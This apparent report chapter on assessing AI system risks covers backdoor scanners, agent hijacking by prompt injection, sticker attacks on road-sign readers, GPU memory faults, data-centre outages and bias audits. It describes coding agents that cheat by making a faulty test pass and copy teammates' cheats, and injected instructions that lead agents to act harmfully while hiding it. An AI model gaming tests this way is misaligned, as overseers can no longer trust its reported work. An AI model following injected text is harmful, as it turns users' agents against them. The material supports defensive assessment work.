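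The false-alarm figures are less reassuring than they look. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all thirteen of Microsoft's clean models. The clean models in such tests also tend to closely resemble the backdoored ones. *EntropyScan* trained both kinds with identical settings, which is a fair way to isolate the backdoor, but models from different suppliers vary much more. The two false alarms in the third row came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model. The published method had performed well only because every earlier test used the same rate.

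The language model in the last row had a different weakness. It reviewed models with a hidden rule that redirected web addresses, and it flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models. When its instructions described the redirect as intended, it flagged only 1. An assessor who uses such a reviewer should not let the supplier write the description of what the model is meant to do.

Independent tests are less favourable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model was related to the backdoor. Microsoft had warned that its method works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response. The method also needs access to the model's files, so it can't be used on models available only as an online service.

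*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's files and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy for comparison. No method reliably found every backdoor. The best one tried candidate triggers and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger in the list of candidates, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. A defender would have to guess the trigger, which may be feasible for one word but is much harder for a phrase, because 24,000 words make about 14 trillion three-word phrases.

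Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 models on a public sharing site has a backdoor, and a company scans 100,000 of them. With the rates in the last row of the table, the scanner would correctly flag about 85 models and wrongly flag about 2,200. Scanning is still worthwhile if someone can examine the flagged models or choose others. A clean result should lower the estimated likelihood of a backdoor, but how much depends on how closely the models used to test the scanner resemble the one being assessed.

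### Attacks on a model in use

An attacker who cannot alter the data or the model can still choose the model's inputs. Hughes and colleagues found evidence of such evasion while trying to recover triggers planted in poisoned models. They tried three automatic search methods that use a model's parameters to find inputs with a chosen effect. None recovered the triggers, but the searches found other strings of text that made the models comply with requests they should have refused, which an attacker could exploit. However, the researchers noticed that poisoning made models easier to fool in general, so the result may exaggerate the danger for clean models. An attacker would also need the model's files to run these searches.

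Microsoft's scanner relies on extracting training data. When its researchers prompted backdoored models with only the markers that normally frame a conversation, the models repeated fragments of their training examples. A model that a hospital had trained on its correspondence could expose a patient's letter in the same way. The scanner work doesn't establish how likely this is, because the models leaked the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones.

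Researchers have measured prompt injection most extensively. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI staff gave an agent ordinary office, travel, messaging and banking tasks in a simulated environment and hid instructions in the material it had to read. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than most models of its time.

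The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The 11% figure therefore measured the model's resistance to old attacks and greatly understated what a determined attacker could do.

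Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The smaller rise means that some attacks rarely work however often someone repeats them, so an assessor should not calculate long-run risk from an average success rate. CAISI also recommends looking at each task separately, because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email does far less damage than one that runs a malicious program.

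A competition in late 2025 tested a wider range of models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer to the user. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

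The reported success rates are not an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, although Dziemian and colleagues describe their results that way. Their reason is that participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and the attempts include many that participants never submitted for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 13% of submissions and 3% of attempts. An attack that worked but left a visible sign usually did not count as a success, even though it could still have emptied a bank account.

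The most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most resistant, so choosing a resistant model is a real defence. More capable models were not consistently safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat resistant models often worked on more vulnerable ones too, while the reverse was less common. A company that uses a vulnerable model is therefore also exposed to attacks developed for other models.

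Published success rates for separate defences need similar caution. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers have easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% by adapting to them. All 13 models are now at least a year old, and the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A newer contest offers prizes for attacks on agents in the form that companies sell. Its results will be a better guide for buyers than any fixed set of old attacks.

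### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents' instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway.

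Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. The main cause was a sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among single agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

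Agents may copy a recorded cheat because its label acts as permission, or because the record supplies working code for a problem that honest code cannot pass. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too. Permission clearly matters, but so does seeing the code. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, though Vaid has not tested this.

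Early warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that an automatic check does not accept a cheat before anyone can object.

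In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread evidently depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. About 80% of the sessions used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

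Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents had no honest way to pass. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less staged case, in which a group of Google DeepMind agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make unproved statements pass the automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. As in Vaid's teams, an automatic check accepted a cheat and a shared record passed it on.

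It is harder to tell how much agents influenced one another in a real incident among OpenAI agents in July 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board involved unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. An organisation that plans to run agents in teams should still test them in teams, because testing single agents would have shown a cheating rate of 7% for Vaid's model.

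### From the laboratory to a real system

Each attack experiment assumes a certain level of access, and an assessor has to ask who has that access to the system in question.

| Experiment | What the attacker could do | Who might be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Add 250 documents to the training text, with no filter in the way | An employee who handles the data, or an outsider who gets enough text past the filters |
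| Hu and colleagues, main result | Supply 0.1% of the training text | Someone who can get about half a million documents into the collection |
| *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* | Edit the model's parameters | The supplier, or an intruder who can change the file |
| CAISI | Hide instructions in material the agent reads, after practising on the same model | Anyone who can send the agent an email and has access to the same model |
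| Dziemian and colleagues | The same, while seeing the conversation and knowing the target action | An insider, or an outsider who has studied the agent closely |

The welfare office in the earlier example trains its fraud model on its own records, so comments planted on the web cannot get into its training data. A clerk who can edit old results is a more realistic attacker and needs no knowledge of machine learning. If the office later adds an assistant that reads claimants' emails, every claimant will be able to do much of what CAISI's testers did.

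The models in the experiments also differ from those in use. Pretraining a large model is expensive, so the biggest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable to their attack, but acknowledge that confirming this would take a much bigger budget. Researchers also tend to develop and publish attacks that work, so the high share of successes in the literature is a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. Failures such as the planted advertisements deserve more attention than they get.

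These experiments can estimate the chance that an attempted attack works, but not the chance that someone attempts one in a given year. Multiplying the two gives roughly the yearly chance of a successful attack. The welfare office put the yearly chance of altered training records between 0.001 and 0.2. If an experiment showed that such tampering works nine times out of ten, that range would hardly change, because most of the uncertainty is about whether any employee will try.

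## Tests and field evidence on physical threats

Physical threats can affect an AI system through its sensors, its chips, and the buildings and power lines that keep it running. Researchers have tested sensors most thoroughly, mainly by altering road signs. The evidence on chips comes from a few laboratory studies. Most public information about damage to data centres comes from news reports and the operators.

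### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that an image classifier would label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This is evasion through a physical object instead of a digital file. The classifier gave the wrong label in every photograph taken from fixed positions. When the researchers drove towards the sign and tested every tenth frame of video, it gave the wrong label in 84.8% of those frames.

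The attack was much easier in this experiment than it would be on a real road. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves and had full access to it when they designed the stickers. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the scene. When the cropping was partly random, the share of images classified as the attackers intended fell to about 70%. The test car never went faster than 20 mph.

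*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that systems designed to find objects in a whole scene still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack worked on such systems too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, but it did not establish how many products were vulnerable.

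### Why most attacks failed on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sticker attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in 2025 at NDSS, a security conference. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from best-selling US brands, each with a feature that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. They then recreated three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available AI models and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars.

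The researchers tested 30 combinations of signs, attacks, models and cars, running each one three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed on one research model were tried on another. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, but was used in one of the two successful combinations.

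Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is how the cars store what they detect. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its position, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool them throughout their approach.

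If the car has ten separate chances to detect the sign and the stickers work 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making a false sign appear becomes easier, because one mistake is enough. If the car makes that mistake 10% of the time at each chance, the false sign gets into its memory with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Earlier studies usually averaged results over video frames, which would give 90% and 10% for these two attacks. When Wang and colleagues recalculated some published results to account for the memory, success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

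However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because all six attacks on a car without it also failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Differences between the research models and the cars' own software probably matter at least as much.

The tests also have limits as a guide to safety. They took place on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. Three failed attacks in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence, although 84 failures in 90 runs are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

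The tests also used attacks that nobody had adapted to these cars. In CAISI's tests of AI agents, new attacks developed against a particular model worked far more often than existing ones, and attacks adapted to these cars could also work more often. An assessor therefore can't take either 84.8% or 6.67% as the risk for a particular car. A useful test covers the complete product, including its memory and what the car does after it reads the sign.

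### Waymo and the construction zones

A car can also misjudge its surroundings when nobody is trying to fool it. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold traffic back. Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, that the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard".

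Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country, its second such pause of the year. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

These incidents are examples of an accidental physical threat. A road crew can change overnight which lanes are safe, and a driverless car has to detect the change from cones, signs and people in high-visibility vests.

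Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo also said that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The 82% figure counts only crashes that hurt someone, so if Waymo is right, the incidents would not have affected it even if they had happened before June.

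The figure is also an average. Suppose freeways accounted for 2% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles. Waymo could then have three times the human crash rate on freeways and 88% fewer crashes everywhere else, and still report 82% fewer overall. There is no evidence that its freeway record is that bad, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

Waymo did the counting and chose the human drivers for the comparison, and no one outside the company seems to have checked this figure. Waymo's involvement does not make the figure wrong, and a difference that large would probably remain even if the method had some errors. An independent assessor would still want the number of miles on each type of road, the individual crash reports, and the rule for choosing comparable human drivers. For construction zones, the assessor would also need a count of wrong entries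 and near-misses, which perhaps only Waymo has.

### Memory faults in AI chips

Most large AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which store the model's parameters in memory as bits (ones and zeros). In a common 16-bit format, a single wrong bit can turn a stored 0.5 into 32,768, which the model then uses in later calculations.

Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips known for more than a decade, lets one program corrupt data it has no permission to change. Early studies examined the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that Rowhammer also affects the NVIDIA A6000, a GPU popular in workstations and available from cloud providers. The researchers used the resulting errors to make machine learning models less accurate.

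*GPUThor* (2026) reports that NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory (ECC) as the main defence. ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. A common version repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two, which is enough when errors are rare, as they were in the first GPU attacks. Those attacks produced far fewer errors than attacks on ordinary processors.

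*GPUThor*, from September 2026, reports up to 23,500 times as many errors as earlier GPU attacks and concludes that ECC is not a secure defence for GPUs. Other studies before it had shown that an attacker could use such errors to take control of the whole computer, which is more serious than making a model less accurate. An operator should still switch ECC on, because it corrects ordinary faults and makes an attack harder, but a threat model that lists the problem as solved by ECC is now out of date.

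An attacker has to run a program on the GPU that holds the model, so the threat depends on who shares the hardware. Outsiders pose little threat to a company that uses its own machine and keeps it locked up. A company that rents part of a GPU has to ask the cloud provider how it separates customers, and may prefer to pay for a whole machine.

Checking the hash of the model's file would miss this kind of tampering, because only the copy in the GPU's memory has changed. An operator could instead run a fixed set of test inputs regularly and reload the model if the answers change. That would catch a large loss of accuracy, whatever its cause, but probably not an error that affects only a few unusual inputs.

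These are laboratory results, and no attack of this kind on a working AI service seems to have become public.

### Lightning, building work and drones

The public evidence on data centres is thin. It consists of a handful of events, mostly as the operators described them, and small failures that customers never noticed are missing. Here are four of the best-documented cases:

| When | What happened | Effect on AI services |
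|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Power failed in a cloud provider's data centre | Error rates above 90% for ChatGPT and other OpenAI products |
| July 2025 | Lightning led to cooling problems at a Groq data centre | Groq's service degraded worldwide for 16 minutes |
| From March 2026 | Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf | Customers permanently lost data, but no confirmed outage of a particular AI service |
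| September 2026 | Building work disrupted a power line to a data centre in Memphis | Grok was down for more than three and a half hours |

In the first two cases, a local fault spread because of how the company had organised its systems. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but switching a whole region over to them required manual work by the cloud provider. ChatGPT took almost eight hours to recover fully. Groq, which runs AI models for other businesses and is unrelated to the chatbot Grok, had to switch off every server in the building. Groq's *Cooling Issue in US Central Region Data Center* (2025) explains that the program that assigns models to servers worldwide was running in that building. Moving it elsewhere restarted every model the company ran.

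The Gulf attacks were far more destructive. In March 2026, drones struck two facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage. The harm looked modest at first. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, described the disruption as local and limited, and quoted an IT professor as saying that AWS usually designs its services so that losing one data centre matters little. Chan also noted that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

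A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April. On 15 September, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved, some using backups. AWS places the zones of a region within 100 km of one another, which protects against a fire or a local power cut but less well against a war. The welfare office in the earlier example would make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it kept its server and only backup in the same basement, as it planned.

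Failures that follow such events may have other causes. Claude went down on 2 March 2026, just after the strikes, and some people assumed the strikes were responsible. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) located the fault mainly in the website and login system, and later in some of the functions that other companies' software uses. Feng argued in his blog post *Claude's Global Outage* that drones were probably not the cause, because outside software could mostly still connect to Claude.

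ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed its Memphis data centre, OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Xinhua noted in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

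A shared cause is more plausible for Claude than for ChatGPT. SpaceX had rented a data centre called Colossus 1 to Anthropic (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, June 2026). The power failure affected companies that rent computing from SpaceX, including Anthropic and Google, according to 杨 (*SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*), who drew on reporting by The Information. 杨 also wrote that frequent power cuts in the site's early days caused researchers to lose some of their progress in training models. Physical threats therefore matter during development as well as in operation. SpaceX has since begun adding backup power and cooling, and plans to test sites more fully before using them.

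A business that pays for Grok and keeps Claude as a fallback may therefore depend on the same landlord for both. Its assessor should ask each supplier where the service runs and who owns the building, although suppliers may not answer. Ticong recommends temporarily switching off the main model to see whether staff can finish the same task with the fallback. This tests the handover well, but it will not reveal whether both services depend on the same power line.

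### Who should assess physical threats

Assessing physical threats requires people who know the site and the equipment, such as an electrical engineer for the power supply, a hardware specialist for memory faults, and, for a driverless car, someone who manages roadworks. A data scientist can look for poisoned records in a training set, but the training set contains no information about whether a cooling system will survive a lightning strike. The assessment therefore also needs maintenance logs, memory error counts, flood maps, and records of what the system did in unusual places. Each location needs its own assessment, because the same model can be safe in one city and drive into closed lanes in another.

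The likelihood of ordinary accidents is often easier to estimate than that of attacks on AI. Power companies record outages and insurers study floods, but nobody has comparable figures for poisoned training data. Deliberate physical attacks are as hard to predict as other attacks. A company assessing a Gulf data centre in 2025 could have found years of data on power failures but little basis for estimating the chance of a drone strike.

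Many AI threat models leave out these questions by assuming that the hardware is trustworthy. The AI layer of Polemi and Praça's framework for ENISA assumes that an earlier layer of ordinary cybersecurity has already secured the equipment. Mauri and Damiani's solar power example relies on a similar assumption about its sensors, since a correctly signed reading can still come from a dirty or damaged one. Nobody seems to have counted how many published threat models make this assumption.

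Dividing the work this way is reasonable if someone checks the equipment and passes on the results. Otherwise, both teams can miss a threat. With a memory fault, the hardware team may find that the chip passes its routine tests, and the AI team may find that the model file matches the approved version, even though the model is giving wrong answers. The simplest safeguard is to write down each assumption about hardware, sensors and power in the AI threat model, with the name of the person who has to confirm it and the date of the last check.

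## Audits and experiments on bias

Staff notice a power cut within seconds but can run a system for years without noticing that it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Each wrong decision looks like an isolated error, and the pattern appears only when someone counts the errors by group. Controlling bias therefore requires someone to do this count and act when the difference between groups exceeds the agreed limit.

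Some organisations have never tested their models for bias. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists examined models that European authorities use to look for welfare fraud. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

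### Where unfair errors come from

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe two models that do worse for women. The first misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and it improves when its developer adds more records of female patients. The second rates job applicants, and adding data on female applicants doesn't improve it. It learns from scores given by human assessors, so more scores from the same assessors only repeat their prejudice.

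"Biased data" would describe both cases but would not tell either developer what to do. Suresh and Guttag therefore distinguish seven sources of harm by where they enter a system's life:

| Source | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world the data describe | Software that learns from news articles associates "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | Data collection | A model trained mostly on Western photos is worse at recognising bridegrooms in Pakistan |
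| Measurement bias | Choice of data and labels | Arrests stand in for crimes, although police patrol some communities more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | Model building | A general-purpose tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression |
| Learning bias | Training | Compressing a model makes it less accurate on rare cases |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | A test set contains few dark-skinned women, so nobody notices the errors on their faces |
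| Deployment bias | Use | Courts use a score meant to predict reoffending to set the length of sentences |

Six of the seven arise before anyone uses the system, so preventing them is mostly a task for design and development. The list has no separate entry for changes during operation, although Suresh and Guttag note that a model's decisions can affect the data it later learns from.

NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) uses three broader categories. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose rules and habits favour some groups, even if nobody intends it. Statistical bias comes from systematic errors in data or calculations, such as an unrepresentative sample. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people take, for example when an investigator looks only for evidence that confirms a model's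 alert.

Schwartz and colleagues warn that organisations tend to concentrate on statistical bias because it has technical remedies. They consider it impossible to eliminate the risk of bias, and recommend assessing a system thoroughly before deployment to make sure that it stays within preset limits.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An algorithm played a leading role in a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Amsterdam then tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. In response to a public records request, it gave several versions of the model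 and its results to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. None of the information stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some of it could act as a proxy for either. The model was trained on past investigations, and the city admitted that their labels were open to interpretation.

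The city and the journalists could measure fairness in several ways. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

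Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city had to choose among them, as expected from the proofs on fairness measures. It chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and rejected the last as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The chosen measure has a weakness, because even if the city had equalised the second row, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing to investigate.

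Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' selections had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

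To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western nationality and a suspicious application. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the city had not tried to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

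The model then screened every new application in a live pilot from June to August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also failed in its main purpose, as the number of investigations rose while the chance that one would find something hardly changed. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

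Lighthouse Reports had an explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants of summer 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, and part of the change in bias may be due to chance, since three months of applications provided few cases for each group.

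The pilot completely replaced the old process, so the city also could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better with the same applicants. Leaving a random tenth of applications to caseworkers would have allowed a comparison.

The audit has its own limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them only totals. The city could not exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures differed from those in its own bias report. The journalists found no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

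Amsterdam also completed three formal assessments for Smart Check, including one on data protection, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. But the city learned about the reversed bias only by measuring errors again under live conditions. By then, some applicants had already gone through an unnecessary investigation. A correction that works on old cases justifies only a cautious pilot.

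### Errors in police photo searches

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software gives each photo a similarity score and can be set to report only those above a threshold. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test it. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used pictures of 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 photos with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

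When a volunteer had a photo in the database and the testers set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who had no photo there, so that any reported match was false. The table gives the share of those searches that produced a false match at each threshold:

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
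|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Press coverage focused on the third row, in which Black women had almost 100 times as many false matches as white women. That ratio is unreliable because the standard error for white women is as large as their figure, which suggests that all their false matches came from one volunteer. At the looser setting of 0.70, the ratio is less than five, but the gap is 57 percentage points instead of 10. An auditor who reported only ratios could therefore make the stricter setting look less fair.

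At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the rate of correct matches is also unequal. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

These rates do not apply directly to police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear, and the real database is about a hundred times larger and has a different mix of people. The test also left out the officers who review each result. A false match mainly harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does.

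*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs had already known about the bias since September 2024, from an earlier review by the same laboratory. They raised the matching threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

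Nobody has published which thresholds the police used, so it is hard to know how many correct identifications they lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct identifications by about seven percentage points. The police saw a far larger fall, from 56% to 14%. Either real police pictures are much poorer than the test pictures, or many of the lost "leads" were innocent people. The police could have found out which by checking a sample of those leads.

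The police lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement published by DESIblitz. He said the decision "was not taken lightly" and that forces had reissued training and guidance so that officers would use the existing safeguards. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

Inspectors later found weaknesses in those safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting, says that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence, and that some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries. An assessor who accepts human review as the remedy for a biased model should test the reviewers too, for example by giving them known false matches and counting how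 many they reject.

Communication about the bias also failed. Ministers knew about it in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, heard about it more than a year later and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans, announced in November 2026, for a law on police use of such technology and an independent body that can enforce standards.

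An audit applies only to the product tested. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* traced one accuracy figure to a test of software that two other forces use, not the software Essex Police had installed.

### Changing one detail about a patient

Auditors can test a language model for bias by changing a person's description and keeping everything else the same. Omar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions, one with no social details and 31 that assigned the patient to a group, for example by race, income or housing.

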